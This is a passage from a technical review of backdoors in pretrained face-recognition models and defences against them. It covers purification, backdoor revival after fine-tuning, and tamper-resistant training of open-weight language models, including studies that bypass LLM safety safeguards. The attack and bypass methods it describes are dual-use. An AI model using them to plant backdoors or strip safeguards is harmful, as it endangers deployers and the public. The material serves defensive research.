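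Regular security audits are the only one of OWASP's five measures aimed at finding a problem in a finished model. OWASP doesn't specify what the auditor should test, so an audit could cover passwords, servers and access rights without examining the weights. A useful audit of a face extractor would search for triggers without using labels, both before and after fine-tuning, and compare the extractor with one from an unrelated supplier.

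## Removing an inherited backdoor

A developer can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Purification changes the model's weights to remove a suspected backdoor while keeping its normal accuracy. The developer can do this before or after fine-tuning. A run-time filter leaves the weights alone and checks each image for a trigger. Researchers can measure how well these defences work because they know the trigger. A developer who doesn't know it can measure how much a defence reduces accuracy, but not whether it has worked.

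### Pruning idle neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced Fine-Pruning in 2018. It assumes that a backdoor relies on neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. The developer runs clean images through the model, records how active each neuron is and switches off the least active ones. They then fine-tune the model on clean images to recover the lost accuracy. The method needs only part of the clean training data.

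Yao and colleagues tried Fine-Pruning on their latent backdoor in the classifier for 65 public figures. Pruning the pretrained model had no noticeable effect on the attack. When they pruned the downstream model instead, the attack's success rate began to fall only after they removed 25% of the neurons. By the end, the classifier's accuracy was below 11.5%.

A likely reason is that the latent trigger imitates the target's features, so the neurons that respond to it are the same ones the classifier needs to recognise the target. Those neurons are also active on clean images.

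Yao and colleagues also tried blurring every image before classification, because their attack depends on a precisely computed pattern. Blurring the images enough to bring the attack's success rate below 20% also lowered accuracy to below 65%. Of the four defences they tested, only training more layers stopped the attack.

### Copying a cleaner model

Distillation trains one network to imitate another. In neural attention distillation, a method from 2021, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small set of clean images. They then train the suspect model to match the copy's attention maps, which record where in an image each layer responds most strongly. The copy comes from the suspect model, so it may still contain some of the backdoor.

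*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) introduced MIMIC, a method for encoders that learned from unlabelled images. MIMIC trains a new network to imitate the suspect encoder, starting from random weights so that the network inherits none of the encoder's weights. It uses mutual information between each layer and the encoder's final features to locate the useful knowledge to copy. The paper reports that MIMIC greatly reduced the success of two attacks and beat seven other defences with less than 5% of the clean data.

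Five per cent of the training images is a modest amount for a laboratory but a large one for an employer. For VGG-Face, it would be 130,000 photographs.

### Fine-tuning that moves the weights further

Ordinary fine-tuning is the defence that takes the least effort, and how well it works depends partly on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) planted four kinds of backdoor in classifiers of small everyday pictures by poisoning the training data. Retraining the last layer alone cut the attack's success rate to below 5% when the attacker had altered at least 10% of the training images, but had no effect at 1% or 0.5%. The table gives averages over the four attacks at these two lower rates.

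| What the defender trains | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| The last layer | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| The whole network | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| The whole network, with a new last layer | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| Everything except a new last layer, which stays random | 91.81% | 15.11% |

Min and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the features that reach the last layer. When many images are poisoned, the network learns distinct features for triggered images, and a retrained last layer can easily separate them from the target class. When few are poisoned, the features of triggered images overlap with those of genuine images of the target, so the defender has to change the features themselves.

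The fourth row resembles how a developer would adapt a pretrained classifier with full fine-tuning, and the trigger still worked about half the time. However, the new last layer learned the same ten classes as the old one, whereas a face classifier for new people might not include the attacker's target.

Feature shift tuning, the method Min and colleagues propose, also gives the network a new last layer and trains everything, but adds a penalty for resembling the old one. If *w* is the list of weights in the new last layer and *w*₀ the list in the original, the developer makes this sum as small as possible:

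clean error + *α* · (*w* · *w*₀)

The length of *w* stays equal to that of *w*₀, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. If *w*₀ is (3, 4), the product is 25 when *w* is the same and 0 when *w* is (4, −3), at right angles to it. The penalty therefore turns the last layer away from its old direction. The earlier layers then have to change their features for the model to keep classifying clean images correctly, but nothing in clean training makes the trigger's features change to match.

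Min and colleagues report that feature shift tuning protected models more consistently than earlier methods while maintaining accuracy. They also report that it took ten passes through the data and still worked with only 50 clean images.

The penalty makes sense only if the old and new last layers represent the same classes. A developer who turns a celebrity model into an employee classifier would have to build that classifier first, then purify it using the classifier's last layer as *w*₀. A feature extractor has no classification layer until the developer adds a training head.

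FT-SAM, from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), changes the training steps instead. At each step it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the error on clean images, calculates the correction there, and applies it to the original weights. In one of the paper's tests, against an attack that gives every image a different trigger, FT-SAM cut the attack's success rate from 68.53% to 1.47%, while accuracy rose from 91.15% to 93.31%. Fine-Pruning left the success rate at 20.81% and ordinary fine-tuning left it at 66.97%, while neural attention distillation raised it to 84.92%.

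### Tests on Poison-then-Hide

The attacks in those experiments came from poisoned training data, and the defender kept the original task. Jin and colleagues tested several defences, but not FT-SAM or feature shift tuning, on a backdoor that a developer inherits and then activates by fine-tuning on a new task. For the ResNet-50 networks for aerial photographs, the baseline was an attack success rate of 87.05%, measured after fine-tuning without any defence.

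| Defence | Applied to | Attack success just after the defence | Attack success after further clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Released model | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| Pruning | Fine-tuned model | 20.13% | 47.63% |
| MIMIC, copying a clean encoder | Released model | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| MIMIC, copying a clean encoder | Fine-tuned model | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MIMIC, copying a pruned encoder | Released model | 3.80% | 47.49% |
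| MIMIC, copying a pruned encoder | Fine-tuned model | 2.89% | 25.06% |

Pruning the released model barely reduced its accuracy, which was still 92.22% after fine-tuning, but the trigger kept working more than half the time. Pruning the fine-tuned model instead cut the attack's success rate to 20.13%, but it also cut accuracy from about 92% to 61.69%. Further clean training restored accuracy to 92.38% and raised the attack's success rate back to 47.63%. Since Fine-Pruning consists of pruning followed by clean fine-tuning, 47.63% is the fairer figure for the whole method.

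Jin and colleagues reversed the direction of MIMIC, so that the suspect encoder learns to imitate a reference encoder. The results were best when the reference was clean, but a developer who has a clean encoder could use it instead. Tests with a pruned reference are more realistic, and in these the backdoor returned to 25% or 47%.

The figures taken just after MIMIC is applied may also overstate how well it works. Even a trigger with no effect scores about 2% on this test, so a rate of 0.33% suggests that the treated model also failed to recognise real parking lots. Jin and colleagues give no accuracy figures for MIMIC, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

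Purifying a model after fine-tuning left a weaker backdoor than purifying it before fine-tuning in all three comparisons. But the averages come from five runs that varied widely, and the 47.49% average has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

They also tried MARTINI, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the model on triggered images with their correct labels. Accuracy fell from 92.21% to 61.97%, and the real trigger still worked 99.85% of the time. After clean fine-tuning restored the accuracy, the trigger worked 81.50% of the time. This kind of defence depends on recovering the right trigger, which is difficult for inherited backdoors. When Yao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a downstream model with the latent face backdoor, it produced a pattern very different from the real trigger. CLIP-Inspector recovered a useful trigger from Poison-then-Hide, but only in CLIP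 models.

### Backdoors that come back

A purified model can stop responding to a trigger and still contain most of what it needs to respond again. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by trying to restore the backdoor in purified models. They retrained each model for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The retraining used less than 1% as many triggered images as the original attack.

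All five purification methods they tested failed, including FT-SAM and feature shift tuning. The attack's success rate recovered to an average of about 85% after feature shift tuning, which Min and Qin had helped design a year earlier, and to about 82% after ANP, a newer pruning method.

When Min and colleagues gave clean models the same retraining, attack success rates stayed low. The retraining was therefore not enough to teach a new backdoor, and the purified models must have kept something that made the old one easy to relearn.

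The rate also stayed low in models purified with the real trigger. The researchers made these by fine-tuning the backdoored model on triggered images with correct labels. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, but it shows that thorough removal is possible, and it gave the researchers a model to compare with the others.

They compared the models by moving in a straight line from the purified weights to the backdoored ones:

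*W*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) · *W*(purified) + *t* · *W*(backdoored)

The line runs from the purified model at *t* = 0 to the backdoored one at *t* = 1. The usual methods produce a purified model in which the trigger fails, but a short move along the line towards the backdoored model makes it work again. Purification with the real trigger produces a model much further from the backdoored one. The researchers propose path-aware minimisation, which computes corrections at a point partway along the line and applies them to the purified model, pushing it further from the backdoor. They report that attack success rates then stayed low after retraining. However, the method has to reconstruct the trigger first, so it might have the same trouble with an inherited backdoor as MARTINI does.

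A more serious objection is that an honest developer would never retrain a model on triggered images. Min and colleagues accept that an attacker usually can't change a purified model's weights, and offer a second attack that changes only the input image. It adds a computed disturbance, at most about 6% of the brightness range, to an image that already carries the trigger. The model then responds much as the retrained version would. But computing the disturbance requires comparing the purified model with a retrained copy of it, and a malicious supplier would not normally have the company's final weights. The disturbance also fooled clean models until the researchers added a term to the calculation to prevent this, so part of its effect came from weaknesses that any network has.

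Jin and colleagues' results are therefore more worrying for transfer learning, even though their rebounds were smaller. Their backdoors came back after clean fine-tuning alone, which a company might do for an ordinary reason such as a new camera. A low attack success rate just after purification doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. To test for removal, a researcher needs to fine-tune the purified model again on clean data, retry the trigger, and repeat both steps on a model that never had a backdoor, for comparison.

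### Filtering faces at run time

Two defences designed for face recognition work on the images instead of the weights. Both were tested against poisoned training data, not against a backdoor in a downloaded model.

BA-BAM, a 2022 method by Zelenkova and colleagues, uses a classifier to separate clean face images from poisoned ones, then adds random noise only to the poisoned images. The noise stops the recognition network from learning the trigger but leaves the rest of the photograph useful for training. In tests against an attacker who hides a trigger in correctly labelled training photographs, the method cut the attack's success rate to 20% or less and reduced accuracy by at most 2.4%.

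An inherited model has already learned its trigger, so cleaning the company's own photographs won't remove the backdoor. The company could still use the first step to screen visitors, but a classifier needs examples of poisoned images to learn to recognise them, and a company that doesn't know the trigger has none.

Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, avoid that problem by using general-purpose vision-language models, which can describe an image in words. Their method, TrueBiometric, asks five commercial models whether a photograph contains anything suspicious, such as a sticker or unnatural makeup, and flags it if at least three answer yes. The researchers used it to clean training data and to check images at run time. In two sets of 100 face photographs, it caught all 27 poisoned images, but also flagged 5 of 90 clean photographs in one set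 and 1 of 83 in the other.

The test used only 27 poisoned images, and a filter that missed one in ten would still catch all 27 about 6% of the time. If 500 employees use a door each day, the filter would wrongly stop about 28 of them at the higher false-alarm rate. The test was also easier than screening at a real door, because the researchers added the triggers digitally and their question to the models mentions accessories that look digitally inserted. Real glasses would not look that way. The filter might also miss a faint pattern like the one in Poison-then-Hide, and it would have no trigger to find in an attack that merges two identities.

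TrueBiometric then tries to repair each flagged image by computing noise that makes a classifier trained only on clean photographs more likely to give the correct name. Wahida and colleagues report that this succeeded every time, but the result has little bearing on inherited backdoors. A company with a clean classifier doesn't need the suspect one. The repair also requires the correct name, which a face recognition system at a door has yet to determine, and a stranger has no correct name in the database.

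The repair can also change pixels by up to 55% of the brightness range in one face dataset and 66% in the other. The 2018 attacks usually made face models without backdoors output a name the attacker chose, using changes too small for a person to see. The repair can make far larger changes, so getting the correct name back doesn't prove that the noise removed the trigger.

A company would find it simpler to refuse the flagged image and ask the visitor to take off whatever caused the alarm. This works wherever the backdoor came from, as long as the trigger is visible. But the company would have to either send employees' faces to outside services or find models it can run itself.

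### With only a few face images

An employer with a few hundred staff photographs has enough images to run some of these defences but can't confirm that any of them worked. Feature shift tuning needs the least data, but its 50-image result comes from small pictures in ten classes, with about five images per class. None of these studies tested it on an inherited face backdoor. The employer could add images from public face datasets where their licences allow it, because the faces used to purify an extractor don't have to be those of the employer's staff.

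The employer should finish any fine-tuning before purifying the model, then leave the weights unchanged, because further clean training revived the backdoor in every test of Poison-then-Hide in the table above. An open-set extractor makes this easier because it needs no retraining when someone joins. If the employer retrains the extractor later, it should repeat the purification. Each time the weights change, it also has to enrol everyone again and reset the matching threshold.

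On a small budget, it may be better to add a second extractor from an unrelated supplier, because this needs no training data. The door would open only if both extractors accept the match. If each wrongly rejects 3% of genuine attempts, the pair will wrongly reject at most 6%. A backdoor in one extractor would then not open the door unless its trigger also fools the other, as the wave pattern of Le Roux and colleagues did with several clean extractors.

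## Training models to resist later fine-tuning

A supplier can train a model so that a chosen property is hard to change through later fine-tuning. This happens before a developer receives the model, whereas purification begins afterward. Researchers have developed this kind of training mainly to stop people from misusing open models. Whether it helps a company that downloads a face model depends on who does the training and whom they distrust.

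### Who is protected from whom

An honest supplier may train a model to resist later fine-tuning in order to keep a good property, such as a language model's refusal to answer dangerous requests. This training protects the public from anyone who downloads the model and tries to remove the refusals.

A supplier may also want to block a particular use. For example, it could release a general image model that is hard to fine-tune for guessing people's race from photographs of their faces. This would protect the people in the photographs from the developer who fine-tunes the model.

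A developer may instead want to train a downloaded model so that nothing harmful in it persists, to protect itself and its users from the supplier. Purification methods such as feature shift tuning pursue this by trying to make fine-tuning change the model more.

A supplier who trains a model to keep its refusals, or to resist being fine-tuned for a particular use, treats the person doing the fine-tuning as the adversary, whereas in a transfer-learning attack that person is the victim.

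### Limiting a model to authorised images

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, trained image classifiers to work on one kind of image and fail on another, so that a supplier could stop customers from using a model on data they had no permission for. Leaving out scaling factors and upper limits, the supplier makes this quantity as small as possible:

*E*(authorised) − *E*(forbidden) · *D*

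The two *E* terms are the classifier's errors on authorised and forbidden images, and *D* measures how far apart the network's internal features are for the two groups. Without *D*, the training might change only the last layers, and a customer could restore the forbidden use by retraining those layers on a few labelled images.

An ordinary classifier trained on digits with varied backgrounds also classified 97.0% of plain handwritten digits correctly. When training treated the plain digits as forbidden, that accuracy fell to 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the authorised digits, those with varied backgrounds, dropped only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

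A customer can remove the restriction by fine-tuning on the forbidden images. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SOPHON* with a classifier of everyday objects. After 20 passes through the forbidden images, the classifier labelled 84.4% of them correctly, compared with 84.8% for a model that had never been restricted.

### Rehearsing the adversary's fine-tuning

Later methods simulate fine-tuning during the training itself, on two levels. At the inner level, a simulated adversary fine-tunes a copy of the model for the forbidden task. At the outer level, the supplier adjusts the original weights so that the adversary ends up with a poor result. If *w* stands for the weights the supplier will release and *A*(*w*) for the weights after a simulated attack, the supplier minimises

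*λ* · average of *R*(*A*(*w*)) + *U*(*w*)

*R* is large when the attack has restored the forbidden ability, and the average covers many different attacks. *U* is the error on the model's intended task, and *λ* sets the balance between *R* and *U*. FAB and Poison-then-Hide also simulate fine-tuning, but to keep a backdoor working.

Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a long attack takes too much computation. A common shortcut is to compute the weight update at the adversary's final weights and apply it to the original ones.

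A model with a single weight shows how this works and how it can fail. Suppose the error on the forbidden task is (*w* − 3)², so the adversary wants to reach 3, and each of the adversary's steps halves the remaining distance. If the weight starts at 1, one step takes it to 2, where the error is 1. The supplier finds that a lower starting weight would have left the adversary with a larger error, and moves the start to 0.8. One step now takes the weight to 1.9, where the error is 1.21. But after ten steps the adversary is within about 0.002 of the goal from either start, so moving the start further away only delays an adversary who keeps training.

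A real network has millions of weights and many places where training can get stuck. The supplier hopes to find starting weights from which fine-tuning gets stuck on the forbidden task but still works on the intended one.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed this approach for large pretrained models and suggested a strict test of success. With *n* training examples, the value of a pretrained model to the adversary is

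gain(*n*) = best score from the pretrained weights − best score from random weights

If the gain is zero or negative, the adversary might as well start from nothing.

The researchers tested the method on a very small language model that reads short biographies. The intended task was to identify the person's profession, and the forbidden task was to identify their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a network with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. During training, the simulated adversary took as few as 16 fine-tuning steps. The adversary in the final test could take up to 1,000 steps and try 50 combinations of settings, yet it learned to identify gender about as slowly as it did when starting from random weights. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning,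 made no noticeable difference.

The supplier has to know the forbidden task in advance and have data for it. Henderson and colleagues also did not settle whether a blocked model stays easy to adapt to legitimate new tasks. This omission is serious for a face model that companies are supposed to fine-tune.

### What the simulated adversary should fail at

The obvious choice for *R*, maximizing the adversary's usual training error, causes several problems. For example, when a task has only two answers, the adversary can recover the right answer by reversing the output of a model that is always wrong. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated adversary correct for reversed answers.

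Deng and colleagues found that the training could become unstable. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the usual error pushes on that answer's score with a strength of 1 − *p*, so the push grows as the model gets worse. They replaced this error with one whose push has a strength of *p*, which fades as the model approaches the intended failure.

Deng and colleagues' replacement needs labels and blocks only the task those labels define. A supplier could use it to stop a model from learning to classify face photographs by race while leaving it able to learn to classify them by gender. They also offer a version that needs no labels. It pushes the model towards giving every answer equal probability, which suppresses any classification of those photographs.

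### SOPHON on everyday images

In the main test, Deng and colleagues started with a network trained on ten easy classes from ImageNet and tried to stop anyone from adapting it to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They compared their method, SOPHON, with an unprotected model, training from scratch and non-transferable learning. The adversary fine-tuned for 20 passes through the data.

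| Starting point | Accuracy on the original task | CIFAR-10, all layers trained | CIFAR-10, new last layer, all layers trained | CIFAR-10, only a new last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 62.7% | – | – |
| Unprotected model | 99.6% | 84.8% | 85.1% | 44.5% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

Random guessing is 10% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the protected model learned almost nothing. By Henderson and colleagues' measure, its gain was 15.2 − 62.7, or −47.5 percentage points. The protection lowered accuracy on the original task by 3.4 points.

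In one test, Deng and colleagues tried to stop an image generator trained on everyday pictures from learning to produce faces. After 20 passes through a set of celebrity photographs, the generator's error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for one trained from scratch. This might hinder someone who wants fake photographs of people, but it is of little use to a supplier of face recognition models, whose customers need the model to learn new faces.

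### Language models

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the two-level approach to Llama 3, a language model whose eight billion weights anyone can download. Its method, TAR, first suppresses the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, then trains the model against simulated attempts to restore that knowledge.

They also had trouble when they trained the model to maximize the adversary's usual error. The model learned to produce an enormous error in the first few steps of an attack, after which the adversary quickly recovered. Rewarding the model for staying uncertain worked throughout the simulated attack.

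On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 70.5%. TAR reduced this to 28.1%. The score then averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. With the best of the other methods, it rose back to 61.3%. The attacks simulated during TAR's training lasted only 64 steps, so some of the resistance carried over to much longer attacks.

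TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biosecurity test and by 10.6 percentage points on average over three subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that resistance varied when the adversary trained only a small set of added weights, as LoRA does, or used unusual learning rates. TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

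### How long the resistance lasts

The one-weight example is a reason to test with longer attacks, which Deng and colleagues did. Their main results came from an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that barely changed the protected model. With three others, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still rising after 20 passes, so they continued for another 30. Accuracy then reached 78.8% with one optimiser and 75.6% with Adam, which they had also used in the simulated attacks. With the third, it averaged 49.8%, but varied greatly between runs.

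The two successful attacks ended 10 to 13 percentage points above training from scratch. Deng and colleagues point out that this took about ten times as much training. That may deter someone who lacks computing power, but it matters less to someone who lacks data, and a lack of data is the usual reason for downloading a model. The simulated adversary had taken 50 steps, while 50 passes through the data take about 12,500.

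Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reach similar conclusions about language models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They note that ordinary refusal training can disappear after a few steps of fine-tuning. They also examined several methods meant to last longer, and warn against relying too heavily on these in their current state. They advise researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threats that they have tested rigorously. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) is about why such defences erode as training continues.

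An adversary may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) bypassed TAR and a newer safeguard, SEAM, without further training. Their success rates ranged from 16% to 96%, depending on the model and the test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning does not fully measure whether a model can withstand tampering.

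*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the data before pretraining. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calls this the biggest advance so far. The post is commentary and not a test, but the idea is reasonable because a few steps of fine-tuning cannot restore what a model never learned. An adversary with enough data can still teach it. An honest supplier of face models could filter out poisoned photographs in the same way.

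### Keeping an honest model honest

This kind of training might also help prevent malicious pretraining if the supplier is honest and the attacker is someone else. Suppose a supplier releases a clean face extractor, and an outsider downloads it, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result as a copy of the original. If the extractor resisted that training, the outsider would have to work harder or give up.

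The experiments above don't test this, because they block the learning of a known task with known data, whereas the supplier doesn't know which trigger the outsider will choose. The outsider and a customer would also both train on mostly clean photographs of faces, so it may be hard to block one without hindering the other. An outsider can avoid training by editing the weights directly, as Zehavi and colleagues did to merge two people's identities. For a company that trusts the supplier, checking a digital signature on the file is simpler.

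### When the supplier is the attacker

Training a model to resist fine-tuning does not protect the company if the supplier is malicious, because the supplier decides which properties the training preserves. A method that makes a refusal hard to remove might also make a backdoor hard to remove.

Wang, Xu and colleagues provide evidence for this, although they were trying to help suppliers prove ownership of their models. They treated ordinary images as authorised and the same images with a faint pattern as forbidden. The classifier failed whenever the pattern was present, so a supplier could show who had made the model by demonstrating this failure. To test whether a thief could remove the mark, they fine-tuned the whole network on clean images for 200 passes, using 30% of the original training set. They did this once with the existing classification layers and once with new ones.

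| Images | Ordinary training | Non-transferable learning | After fine-tuning every layer | After fine-tuning with new classification layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with pattern | 81.7% | 14.8% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-10, without pattern | 89.2% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| 12 kinds of object, with pattern | 91.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% | 15.7% |
| 12 kinds of object, without pattern | 92.8% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 92.5% |

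The pattern works as a trigger, and fine-tuning hardly affected it. The column for ordinary training shows that the pattern alone does not cause the effect. Results on six other sets of images were similar, and training a second trigger into the network did not remove the first. Wang, Xu and colleagues warn that a malicious trainer could use their method to plant backdoors in a public model.

Non-transferable learning therefore preserved a trigger but failed as a barrier to fine-tuning in the tests of Deng and colleagues, probably because the fine-tuning data differed. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned on the forbidden images with their correct labels, which directly taught the network what it was supposed not to learn. The imaginary thief fine-tuned on clean images without the pattern. A company that has downloaded a backdoored face model is in the thief's position, because it doesn't know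 the trigger and can't include it in the training data. Backdoors usually don't have to withstand training aimed directly at them, as safeguards do, so the poor durability of safeguards is no reason to expect backdoors to fade as easily.

Such training may preserve a backdoor in a face extractor adapted to new people, but that is still an inference. The tested classifiers kept the same classes and were fine-tuned on images from their original training set. Changing the task or visual style might weaken the response to the trigger, as it did in some tests of Poison-then-Hide. The trigger pattern also altered about three quarters of the pixels, and it caused general errors rather than one chosen answer.

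In an extractor, such a failure would most obviously stop people from matching their own records, but it could also cause false matches. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that increasing the distance *D* separates the groups and makes the features within each group more compact. If that held for faces, the features of everyone with the pattern would fall in the same small region, far from those of ordinary faces. An all-to-one backdoor needs this clustering and an insider who enrols with the pattern.

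According to Kuo and colleagues, SEAM, the newer language-model safeguard, trains a model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary material point in opposite directions. Training the model on harmful material then damages its general abilities. The hibernated backdoor attack also depends on the relation between two gradients, but its designers arranged them so that ordinary training strengthens the backdoor.

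Henderson and colleagues suggest that future self-destructing models might contain concealed changes to the architecture, with hidden triggers that are harder to remove. The architectural backdoor built by Bober-Irizar and colleagues also uses a concealed change to the architecture and a hidden trigger. A company that accepted hidden mechanisms as a safety feature would have no easy way to distinguish them from a backdoor.
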